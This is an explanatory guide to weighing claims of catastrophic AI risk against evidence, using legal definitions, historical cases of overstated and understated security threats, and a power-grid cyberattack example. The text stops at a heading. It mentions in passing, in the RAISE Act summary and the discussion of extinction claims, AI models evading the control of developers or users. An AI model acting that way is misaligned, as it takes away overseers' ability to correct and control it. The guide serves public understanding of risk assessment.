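# Checking whether claims about catastrophic AI risk match the evidence on AI capabilities

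## What a claim about the size of an AI threat contains

Claims about catastrophic AI risk are statements that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale. The harms range from cybercrime costing billions of dollars to biological attacks and human extinction. AI companies make such claims about their own products, and governments, academic researchers and campaigners also make claims of this kind. Critics claim that the danger is small or imaginary. Readers can check both kinds of claim against the same evidence: what AI systems do in tests, what people have done with them, how much harm has already occurred, and how sound the reasoning is from there to harm nobody has seen yet.

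The work starts with taking the claim apart, because most public claims leave something out and readers tend to fill the gap without noticing.

### The parts of a claim

In September 2026, Kristen Welker, host of NBC's *Meet the Press*, asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates whether AI was powerful enough to end all of humanity. He answered that it was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths" (The Daily Beast, *Bill Gates Shares Chilling AI Prediction*). He then named the cause as "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools" (Scribner, 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*).

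A complete claim about the size of a threat covers what the system can do, who would use it (or what it would do by itself), how likely the harm is, how large, by when, and compared with what. Gates's answer includes a capability, that AI can "drive events", but he doesn't specify the events. It also includes an actor, and his mention of bioterrorism a moment later narrows the claim a little. He gives a size, about one in eight of the people now alive, but no probability, and no date beyond the present tense. He compares AI with other weapons, none of which he thinks is as powerful, but the comparison that matters is with what the same people could do without AI.

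Business Today's *Bill Gates warns AI could trigger events causing 'billion deaths'* presents the remark as a point about potential scale rather than a prediction. That seems fair, but without a probability there is very little to check. An event that kills a billion people would cause an average of a million deaths a year if its annual chance were one in a thousand, but a hundred if its chance were one in ten million.

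Reassuring claims can have the same gaps. In Tom's Guide's *Bill Gates warned everyone that AI could cause a billion deaths*, the technology consultant David Linthicum calls the leap from idea to disaster "huge and highly unlikely". He gives no number either, so one reader may take "highly unlikely" to mean one in twenty and another one in a million. He also mostly addresses a different claim from Gates's. He says an AI would need control of infrastructure, weapons, supply chains or biological systems, and the ability to act without human intervention. Gates was talking about malicious people using AI. Linthicum mentions that possibility but doesn't analyze it, so both men's claims could be true.

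### The basic terms

A hypothetical gang of invoice fraudsters can illustrate the main terms in these disputes. A *capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tests it or uses it well. For example, a model in a trial might write fake invoices that most office workers believe are real. A *threat model* describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, to whom, and under which conditions. In this example, the gang buys a list of addresses, has the model write the emails, and collects money from small firms where nobody double-checks invoices.

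The meaning of "threat model" varies. Chin (2025) avoids the term in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* because it implies an attacker, and some AI risks have none. Bales (2025) applies it in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* to any mechanism by which AI might lead to catastrophe. His example is a set of separate harms, including disinformation and job losses, that make one another worse. The wider sense is more useful because some of the largest claims concern AI systems acting by themselves.

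*Expected harm* is the number of attempts, times the chance that one succeeds, times the average harm of a success. If a gang sends 1,000 scam emails a year, 2% of them work and each success takes $5,000 from the victim, the expected harm is $100,000 a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product of frequency, probability and magnitude in its risk models.

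The remaining terms all concern comparison. The *baseline* is the harm or success rate without the AI system. With old templates and translation software, the gang succeeded 1% of the time and took $50,000. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a harmful task with the system than with the other tools they have. In this example, the success rate doubles. *Marginal risk* is the risk that one system or release adds to the risk already there, here another $50,000 a year.

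Uplift and marginal risk can differ. Suppose the model also saves enough time for the gang to send 3,000 emails instead of 1,000. The success rate per email has still only doubled, but expected harm is now $300,000, six times the baseline. Or suppose the gang already had a free model that wrote equally good emails. Then the baseline success rate was already 2%, and the new release adds almost no risk, even though every report of what it can do is accurate.

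### Equal expected harm, unequal threats

Expected harm reduces a threat to one number, which leaves out some important information. A fault that kills one person about a hundred times a year has an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. So does an attack that has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people.

Ten years of the fault would kill about a thousand people, and the deaths in the first year would give a fairly good estimate of its size. Ten years of exposure to the attack would, with a probability of 99.9%, kill nobody. Even if the true chance of the attack were one in 100 a year, which would make the expected harm a hundred times larger, there would still be about a 90% chance of a decade without one. A record without deaths is therefore strong evidence against a claim about frequent small harms, but weak evidence against a claim about a rare huge one. For the same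 reason, people can learn to manage the fault by trial and error, but not the attack.

### Four kinds of claim

Articles about AI threats often combine test results, statements about present risk, forecasts about future systems and probabilities of extinction, sometimes in the same sentence. These claims need quite different evidence.

A test result is the easiest part of a claim to check. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, records that leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. To believe this, a reader needs to know what the tasks were, whether the answers could have been in the training data, how many attempts each system had and who did the marking. The result then holds only for those tasks under those conditions. The same survey found that leading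 systems struggled to count the objects in an image, so a high score on one kind of task is a poor guide to performance on another.

Statements about present risk concern the world outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies had not established whether novices would get such help. To find out, they would need trials in which people attempt the relevant tasks with and without the model, and also some knowledge of who would try, what else those people lack and how well the safeguards hold. Murray and colleagues criticize companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do, which is only the source of a risk, without measuring the risk itself.

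A forecast needs a measured trend, a reason to expect the trend to continue, and a date when people can check the result. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, so a forecast that assumes one of these needs an argument against the others. Many forecasts also depend on other assumptions. Bales, for example, assumes without argument that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. Anyone estimating the probability of such a scenario has to multiply the chance that the assumptions hold by the chance of disaster if they do.

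Some claims give a probability of human extinction, which people in the field call p(doom). Public interest in these estimates rose in September 2026, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. That month a safety researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The word "could" leaves it unclear whether the 10% is the chance that AI becomes able to do this or the chance that it happens. There can be no base rate for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to record it. Forecasters can instead support such a number with a threat model that gives a probability for each step, along with their record on questions that already have answers. Chin finds that writers tend to describe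 the risk of extinction in vague terms, and that few explain the steps by which today's systems would lead to it.

The usual mistake is to treat evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another. A model's high score on a biology test, for example, doesn't by itself show that terrorists are more dangerous this year or that extinction is more likely than previously thought, though either may be true. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they dismiss the risk because current models can't do something. As Bales notes, most people already doubt that present AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and those who worry about one mostly have in mind systems that developers will build in the coming years or decades. A weakness in this year's model is at best indirect evidence about those systems.

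### How large "catastrophic" is

The word "catastrophic" covers harms that differ in size by a factor of millions. American state law is at the low end. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

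The first version of New York's law set the figure at 100 or more people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's figure. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used much higher figures.

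| Where the definition comes from | Harm to people | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, earlier draft | more than 100 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| SB 53, as passed | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, first version | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as amended | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
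| Anthropic (2023), OpenAI (2025) | thousands of deaths (OpenAI adds grave injuries) | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Chin | for example, several million deaths | or severe disruption of the social and political order |
| Bales | destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as in extinction | no figure |

So a company lawyer and a philosopher can agree that AI poses a "catastrophic risk" but mean very different events. The billion deaths in Gates's answer are 20 million times the New York threshold.

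Under the RAISE Act, the harm must arise from a single incident, so a million small frauds would not qualify, whatever their total cost. The incident must also be one of three kinds: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. Falls in share prices don't count as damage. The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, which is close to a test of marginal risk.

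Neither law specifies a likelihood beyond the words "foreseeable and material". Murray and colleagues cite a rule that does, the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that failures which would prevent continued safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Because that rule ties a severity to a frequency, an engineer can try to show that an aircraft meets it, which is impossible with a definition that contains only a severity.

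### Two ways to be wrong

A reader can believe a claim that overstates the threat or dismiss one that is true. Bengio and colleagues describe the policymaker's version as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Overestimating and underestimating a risk can both be expensive. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would fully prevent a $100 billion harm. If a government believes the chance of the harm is 5% when it is really 0.1%, it spends $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. If it believes the chance is 0.1% when it is really 5%, it saves $1 billion but carries an expected loss of $5 billion. The precaution is worth its price if the chance is above 1%, so the government needs to know whether the chance is 0.5% or 2%, but not whether it is 5% or 20%.

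Threat inflation means raising concern about a danger beyond what a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. Besides wasting money, it can delay useful work in medicine and research, draw attention away from the fraud and data leaks that Linthicum considers real now, and make people ignore the next warning. Dismissing a true warning can mean that cheap early precautions are no longer available when people want them, and if the harm is rare and enormous, there may be no second chance. That is a reason to decide carefully what to do, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true, though arguments about AI risk fairly often treat it as evidence.

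### The order of the checks

It helps to check a claim in a fixed order, starting with the easiest checks. The first step is to consider who is making the claim and how similar security warnings turned out, both those that came true and those that did not. The next is to put the claim into numbers and compare them with the harm on record. If the claim still seems plausible, the checker can examine the capability it rests on, first in tests and then, where they exist, in trials of people attempting the task with and without AI. Only then is it worth multiplying the probabilities of the steps from capability to harm. Harms that have never happened leave no record to compare against, so the checker has to rely on methods for estimating rare events, on experts' probabilities, and, where the claim is that AI systems could escape human control, on how those systems have behaved so far. What to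 do about a claim that is still uncertain after these checks is a separate question, to be considered last.

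## How security threats have been overstated and understated

Governments have warned about foreign weapons for decades, and enough files are now open to compare officials' claims with the weapons that existed. Most of the research is about warnings that overstated the threat. After the invasion of Iraq, Thrall and Cramer edited a book on threat inflation, a term they use specifically for efforts by elites to exaggerate threats.

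To show that a claim is inflated, a reader needs a disinterested analysis to compare it with, which can be hard to find. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) gives four signs of inflation, any one of which is enough to identify it: claims beyond what disinterested experts find plausible, worst-case answers to several largely unrelated questions, a lower standard of proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence, and circular arguments. The second sign is especially useful because a reader can check for it without inside knowledge. A country's missiles, biological weapons and contacts with terrorists are separate questions, so an analyst who is honestly uncertain should give some high estimates and some low ones.

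The "marketplace of ideas" in Kaufmann's title is the theory that open debate in a democracy weeds out bad arguments for war, because voters bear the consequences. He argues that open debate failed to do this before the Iraq war. In his 2006 book *Overblown*, the political scientist John Mueller extended the criticism to most security fears and pointed out that an American is more likely to drown in the bath than to die in a terrorist attack. That comparison is fair for an average year, but it doesn't rule out a small chance of a much larger attack.

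### How inflation happens

Government control of secret information is one cause of overstated threats. Before Congress voted in October 2002 on war with Iraq, the Bush administration published part of an intelligence estimate but withheld forty caveats and dissents, according to Kaufmann. Readers of the published part could not know that State Department analysts rejected a central piece of the nuclear case against Iraq. The administration declassified the dissents in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

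Speakers can overstate a threat without relying on secret information, even if everything they say is true, by describing the worst outcome and leaving out its probability. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* compares this worst-case reasoning to telling a beginner on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about skiers who died in avalanches in the Canadian Rockies.

The Cato chapter blames overstated threats mostly on the groups that benefit from them. A weapons program brings large benefits to a few firms, agencies and districts but costs each taxpayer only a few dollars, so only the beneficiaries have a reason to study the threat and talk about it. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) cites the B-70 bomber, which at one point had major work under way in the states of 70 of the 96 senators. These interests also outlast the danger that created them, and an agency has more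 reason to publicize a threat when that threat is fading.

Most people cannot check a claim about a foreign weapon, so they defer to the speaker's authority. In 2010 two senators warned of "catastrophic economic loss" from cyber attack and cited their seats on the Commerce and Intelligence committees instead of giving specifics. News reports can also give a claim authority without adding evidence. In September 2002 the *New York Times*, relying on anonymous officials, reported that Iraq was buying tubes for uranium enrichment, and Vice President Cheney then cited the newspaper on television.

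Finally, some claims are defended in ways that make them fit any evidence. In their 2010 book *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke, a former presidential adviser, and Robert Knake warned of devastating attacks and explained the lack of examples by suggesting that Russia was probably saving its best cyber weapons. That could have been true, but if an attack would have confirmed their warning, the absence of attacks can't also be a reason to believe it.

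### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that autumn. Over the next four years, US intelligence estimates of the Soviet ICBM force rose steeply and then fell sharply.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 10 prototypes at some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | the capacity to have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
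| 1959 | 35 on launchers in mid-1960, 140–200 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that date, 75–125 by mid-1963 |

The 1958 figures were estimates of how many missiles Soviet industry could build. In public debate, people treated them as forecasts of how many the Soviet Union would have, and compared them with the number the United States planned to have. John F. Kennedy spoke of "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival" while campaigning for president in 1960.

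The evidence on Soviet missiles was thin at the time. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* attributes the belief in a missile gap to Soviet secrecy, limited intelligence collection, biased analysis, Soviet boasting and the real success of Soviet tests. In April 1960, a working group of military and intelligence analysts could find only one operational launch site, the test range at Tyuratam. The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) dates the agencies' internal dispute over the size and pace of the program to the estimates of late 1959. The next estimate, published by the Office of the Historian as *National Intelligence Estimate*, set out three possible Soviet programs, on which the director of the CIA and the head of Air Force intelligence took separate positions.

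Better photographs, from U-2 aircraft and then from satellites, largely settled the matter. In the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" of their estimate of Soviet ICBMs. Air Force intelligence dissented and held to about 50 launchers, partly on the grounds that aggressive Soviet foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability." It was inferring capability from intention, a kind of argument that became circular in the Iraq debate. The same photographs showed that the agencies, though badly wrong about ICBMs, had been about right about medium-range missiles, for which the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers, mostly within range of Europe.

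Retellings of the episode need checking too. Brito and Watkins repeat a second-hand claim that the Air Force and its Strategic Air Command estimated 500 to 1,000 Soviet missiles. That figure may refer to an earlier date, and it counts missiles rather than launchers, but it is at least ten times the Air Force's formal position in 1961. The CIA concedes in its *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. One would expect the CIA to conclude this, but the unfair comparison with American plans does support it.

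### Iraq's weapons

In 2002 the Bush administration claimed that Iraq had large stocks of chemical and biological weapons and would, in Cheney's words, have a nuclear weapon "fairly soon". The evidence for these claims varied widely.

The claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear program was weak from the start. According to Kaufmann, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had dismantled the program by the end of 1992. In 2002 the CIA thought Iraq would need at least four to eight years to produce enough material for a bomb. The British government estimated that Iraq would need at least five years if sanctions ended, and would never succeed if they held. The 120,000 tubes were far too many for enrichment, and their coating suited rockets. IAEA inspectors returned in late 2002. By March 7, 2003, they had visited 141 sites and found no sign of a revived program. American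 search teams found none after the war either.

The claims about chemical and biological weapons were also wrong, but they were reasonable as suspicions before the inspectors returned. Iraq had owned such weapons and obstructed earlier inspections, and many independent experts thought it likely that its programs continued. President Bush overstated the certainty by saying as fact that Iraq possessed these weapons, when a Defense Intelligence Agency report in circulation at the time had found "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical ones. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" also grouped chemical and biological weapons with nuclear weapons, which were much more dangerous but which Iraq was unlikely to have. In one poll, 69% of Americans believed that Iraq already had nuclear weapons, which was more than the administration claimed.

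Who was to blame for the mistaken prewar claims about Iraq's weapons is still disputed. Kaufmann argues that the cause was officials choosing the intelligence that suited them, rather than the agencies' own mistakes. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons, and it found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgments. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) presents competing explanations of how the public debate failed. *War in Iraq* (Freedman 2004) describes "a long tradition of overstatement" whenever leaders prepare the public for sacrifice. A reader in March 2003 could check the nuclear claim without settling this dispute, because the inspectors' findings on it were public.

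### Cyber catastrophe

Clarke and Knake described a scenario with refinery explosions, clouds of chlorine gas, colliding airliners, a nationwide blackout and several thousand deaths. They wrote that a handful of states could do this "today, in fifteen minutes."

Most of the public evidence Brito and Watkins reviewed concerned denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a website with more requests than it can handle, as happened in Estonia in 2007. These attacks make websites temporarily unavailable but don't cause physical disasters such as train derailments. Clarke and Knake partly blamed a computer worm for the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, but the official investigation had ruled out malicious software in 2004. They also attributed a 2007 blackout in Brazil to hackers, but three separate inquiries traced it to soot on the insulators. A commission of the Center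 for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had warned that outsiders probed Defense Department computers "hundreds of thousands of times each day," but Brito and Watkins compare a probe to trying a doorknob to see whether the door is locked.

Brito and Watkins also name those who stood to gain from the warnings. Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency who warned that the country would lose a cyberwar, was by then a vice president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Communities in 18 states competed to host the military's new Cyber Command. Brito and Watkins themselves worked at the Mercatus Center, a research center known for opposing regulation, and their article argues against regulating the internet, so one can ask whether they also had something to gain. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on Princeton's technology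 policy blog (CITP Blog), agreed that the topic deserved debate but rejected their conclusions.

Later events supported part of each side's case. In June 2010, soon after *Cyber War* appeared, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm that had damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Brito and Watkins call it "exactly the type of evidence" that officials should produce, since anyone can examine the code. They add that it shows such weapons are possible, but not how probable a blackout is. But somebody had built Stuxnet in secret while sceptics were pointing to the lack of public evidence, so Clarke and Knake were right that states had better weapons than they had shown. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, though no known cyberattack has come close to causing thousands of deaths.

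### Threats that were larger than people thought

After the missile gap, the forecasts went from overstating the Soviet missile force to understating it. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said publicly that the Soviet Union had given up trying to match the American missile force. When the two countries froze their numbers in 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 ICBM launchers built or under construction and the United States had 1,054.

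In 1974 the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared US defense secretaries' published 1960s forecasts of Soviet strategic forces with later counts. The forecasts had usually been too low, and even the high ends of their ranges mostly fell short. He used this finding to argue against the popular belief that the Pentagon always exaggerates threats. The years he chose favored his case, because they came after the false alarm of the missile gap and covered a decade of rapid Soviet building. Critics also replied that some analysts had overestimated Soviet missile defenses in the same period. Still, his result is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that officials inflate threats. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was resisting demands for more American missiles, and low forecasts made that easier. After the missile gap, officials may also have been reluctant to raise another false alarm.

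The Soviet biological weapons program is a worse case of an understated threat. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but it had little idea of the program's scale until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

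Evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program was ambiguous because the same equipment can make vaccines, and the treaty banning such weapons made a huge program seem unlikely. An overstated claim probably also made it easier to doubt that the program existed. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in Southeast Asia, but independent scientists later argued that the supposed residue, known as "yellow rain", was bee droppings.

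The Cato chapter's account of interests also explains why some threats are understated. The chapter predicts that governments will do little about a threat if the response would put heavy costs on a few organizations and spread its benefits thinly over everyone else. Those organizations have an incentive to argue that the threat is small.

### Disasters that preparation prevents

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so in January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing the fault. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the year 2000 problem had been a hoax.

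The lack of serious computer failures in January 2000 is almost no evidence that the Y2K problem was imaginary. Suppose the problem was real, and repairs cut the chance of serious failures from 60% to 5%. A quiet January then had a 95% probability if the problem was real and 100% if it was imaginary. Someone who started out 50% confident that the problem was real should lower that to about 49%.

Sceptics of the spending on the Y2K bug pointed to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which by most accounts spent much less and also had few failures. Defenders replied that these countries depended less on old software, and that late starters received programs that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere. Some faults were missed. A US system for processing spy satellite data failed for days, and a program in an English hospital gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening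 test. The bug was clearly real, since programmers found and corrected it in working systems, but the comparison between countries suggests that part of the spending achieved very little.

### Who gains from claims about AI

Those who speak about AI risk have interests too, and few of these pull in only one direction.

| Speaker | Gains if the threat seems large | Gains if the threat seems small |
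|---|---|---|
| AI developers | their products look powerful; costly rules may keep out smaller rivals | they can release and sell sooner, with fewer rules and less liability |
| Security vendors | they sell more protection | customers keep trusting the protection they have bought |
| Safety organizations | donations, attention and recruits | little, though repeated false alarms would cost them credibility |
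| Companies that release open models | little | they can keep publishing models that nobody can recall |
| Governments | bigger budgets, new powers, support for export controls | investment, military use of AI, no blame for inaction |
| Professional sceptics | little | audiences for books, columns and talks about hype |

Developers are the most complicated case because they benefit both from impressive claims about a model's capabilities in its launch announcement and from concluding in its safety report that it is safe to release. Readers therefore have the most reason to be careful with high claims about capability in the announcement and low claims about risk in the report. Developers also control much of the evidence, as intelligence agencies do, because they choose which tests of unreleased models to publish.

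Some critics see talk of extinction as a business strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives point to future catastrophe so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only their companies seem able to control the technology. He contrasts this with the tobacco industry, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new models in March 2023, but none of them paused. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning and praised its voluntary rules, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

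Many people who warn of catastrophic AI risk gain nothing from AI sales. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the university researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Academics were giving the same warning before these companies existed. California and New York have since passed laws about catastrophic AI risk, which would be unexpected if the warnings were a plan to avoid regulation, though the laws are fairly mild.

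Kayser-Bril's evidence is about timing, and he offers his account of the motive as a guess. He cites nothing comparable to the internal documents that made the case against the tobacco companies strong. AI companies may well have found the warnings useful, which would explain why executives repeat them but would not show whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### What a motive or a list of mistakes can show

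A financial interest in a claim makes it less informative without making it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new type of attack is serious. A security vendor would warn about it in 95% of cases where it was serious and in 80% where it wasn't. The vendor's warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 12%, but it is no reason to go below 10%. A warning from an analyst with nothing to sell, who warns in 80% of serious cases and 10% of the others, should raise the estimate from 10% to about 47%. To justify an increase above 12%, the vendor has to produce evidence that others can check.

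Statements that go against the speaker's own interest deserve extra weight for the same reason. In 1959, while politicians were demanding money for bombers to close a supposed gap with the Soviet Union, the Air Force chief of staff told the Senate that "we are way ahead of them."

A list of famous false alarms doesn't show how often warnings are wrong. An author could fill a chapter with ten spectacular mistakes whether 40 or 150 out of 200 warnings had been correct. Alarmists can just as easily list threats that experts underestimated. In September 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld dismissed estimates that Iraq was at least five to seven years from a nuclear bomb by saying that experts had been "flat wrong" in the same way before the 1991 Gulf War. Kaufmann, however, finds those earlier assessments basically accurate.

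To get a base rate, someone would have to collect every warning of a defined kind over a set period, including the forgotten ones, and decide how to count dangers that preparation averted. Wohlstetter came closer to this than most by studying a whole series of forecasts, but the result applies only to Soviet forces in one decade.

### Warning signs in a text

The cases suggest some signs to look for. A text can contain any of them and still reach a correct conclusion, so they only show where to ask for more evidence.

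- The author describes a worst case and gives no probability, not even a rough one.
- The numbers count activity, such as network probes, and the text treats them as counts of harm.
- One name covers dangers of very different sizes, as "weapons of mass destruction" did.
- An estimate of what somebody could do becomes, a few paragraphs later, a forecast of what they will do.
- Every uncertain question gets the most alarming answer, or every one gets the most comforting answer.
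- The sources lead back to one another, or to the person making the claim.
- The author treats missing evidence as proof of concealment.
- The text gives one figure from a range, or leaves out experts who disagreed.
- The author sells the proposed remedy, or would have to pay for it, and the text doesn't mention this.
- The text reports "no evidence" of a danger without explaining who looked, what they could have found, and which precautions were already in place.

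## Stating the claim in numbers and comparing it with recorded harm

In April 2026 a journalist asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how likely a "world-shaking cyberattack" was that year. He replied that it was "totally possible" and that avoiding it would take a tremendous amount of work, according to The Western Journal's *Devastating Bioweapons, Massive Cyber Attacks* (2026). No outcome could prove him wrong, because he said only that an attack was possible, and if none happened, people could say that the work had prevented it. Somebody has to turn a warning like this into a claim that could be false before anyone can check it, and the speaker rarely does.

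### Restating the warning

Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) warns of an AI-enabled attack that could close hospitals, black out whole cities and disrupt essential government computers. Each of these harms needs its own evidence, so it is easiest to take one, such as the blackout, and fill in the missing details.

| Part | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | who attacks, and with what skill and backing | a state-backed group using AI tools |
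| Target | which systems, and where | electricity companies in one region of the United States |
| Route | how access to computers turns into harm, in outline | the group disconnects supply at many sites at once |
| Unit of harm | something people can count | 5 million people without power for two days |
| Period | a date by which it happens or doesn't | before the end of 2028 |
| Comparison | the same actor without AI, and the largest event on record | see below |

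The figures in the last column are invented, and readers who think they are biased against the warning can replace them. Writing both a mild and a strong version of the warning helps, because readers may worry about the strong version while the evidence supports only the mild one. In a mild version, a city of half a million people loses power for an evening. Hackers did roughly that in Ukraine in 2015, long before today's AI models, so this version needs no new capability. In a strong version, several large cities have no power for weeks, which no hacker has achieved.

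The next step is to convert the harm into physical events. A dollar figure for a blackout depends on the assumed cost of an hour without electricity, whereas engineers can judge whether an attacker could keep power off for a given number of people and hours. Most records of past events also use these units.

Finally, the reader can compare the result with the largest recorded event of the same kind. For attacks on electricity grids, researchers usually cite the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which *Economic Impact Assessment of Denial-of-Service and Time-Delay Attacks on Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2026) describes as the first confirmed cyberattack to cause a large blackout. If each of the 225,000 customers who lost power was a household of 2.5 people, and the power was off for six hours, the attack caused about 3.4 million person-hours without power. The invented claim in the table comes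 to 240 million person-hours, about 70 times as many.

### A $100 billion attack on the US power grid

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe of the non-profit research group GovAI (July 2026), applies this kind of conversion to a cyberattack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. It estimates that such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record has caused.

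A rough calculation gives a similar ratio. A hundred million people without power for 168 hours is about 17 billion person-hours, which is 5,000 times the figure for Ukraine, or 12,000 times if each Ukrainian customer counts as one person. The larger factor is the number of people, which is about 180 times higher, while the outage lasts 28 times longer. Comparing only the number of people would therefore understate the gap by a factor of 28.

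The damage is $1,000 per person for the week, or about $6 per person-hour. At that rate, an attack would have to cut power to 10 million people for a week to cause $10 billion in damage. This estimate is rough, because the cost per hour probably rises as food spoils and hospitals run out of generator fuel.

| Event or scenario | People without power | Hours | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack in Ukraine, 2015 | about 560,000 | 6 | 3.4 million |
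| Technical failure in Spain and Portugal, 2025 | about 60 million | 10 | 600 million |
| $10 billion attack on the US grid | 10 million | 168 | 1.7 billion |
| $100 billion attack on the US grid | 100 million | 168 | 17 billion |

*Nine Days From The Dark* (Walter, 2026) recounts that the grid in Spain and Portugal lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within seconds on April 28, 2025, and that the European network of grid operators later blamed a combination of technical factors. The blackout was not an attack, but it is a useful comparison because it shows that a modern grid can fail for tens of millions of people at once. But operators restored most of the supply in about ten hours, and an attacker who wanted to do $100 billion of damage would have to prevent such a quick recovery.

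GovAI considers two ways of doing so: physically damaging critical equipment, or triggering a cascading blackout and sustaining it. Attackers appear to be limited by operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI finds no single technical step that holds them back. If operational capacity is the limit, a test in which an AI model breaks into one industrial system is weak evidence for the $100 billion claim. Evidence that AI could do the work of a large, well-organized team against many different targets at once would be much stronger.

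The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more worried. It thinks security measures would be unlikely to stop a determined and capable attacker, and it cites a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which disabling only 10% of the targeted generators causes a widespread blackout. This doesn't directly contradict GovAI, since starting a blackout may be much easier than keeping 100 million people without power for a week. The disagreement matters more for the $10 billion attack, which GovAI also considers qualitatively easier.

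GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed specifically for it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict, so the additional risk from better AI is unclear. GovAI thinks $10 billion attacks might be more useful thresholds.

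One popular retelling left out most of this reasoning. Snyder, in *Time To Get Prepared?*, quotes the figures of 100 million people and $100 billion in an article whose title says that AI could cause an extended blackout "at any moment". But GovAI had calculated how large an attack would need to be to cause a chosen amount of damage, without including the probability that anyone would carry one out.

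### Whether later attacks change the comparison

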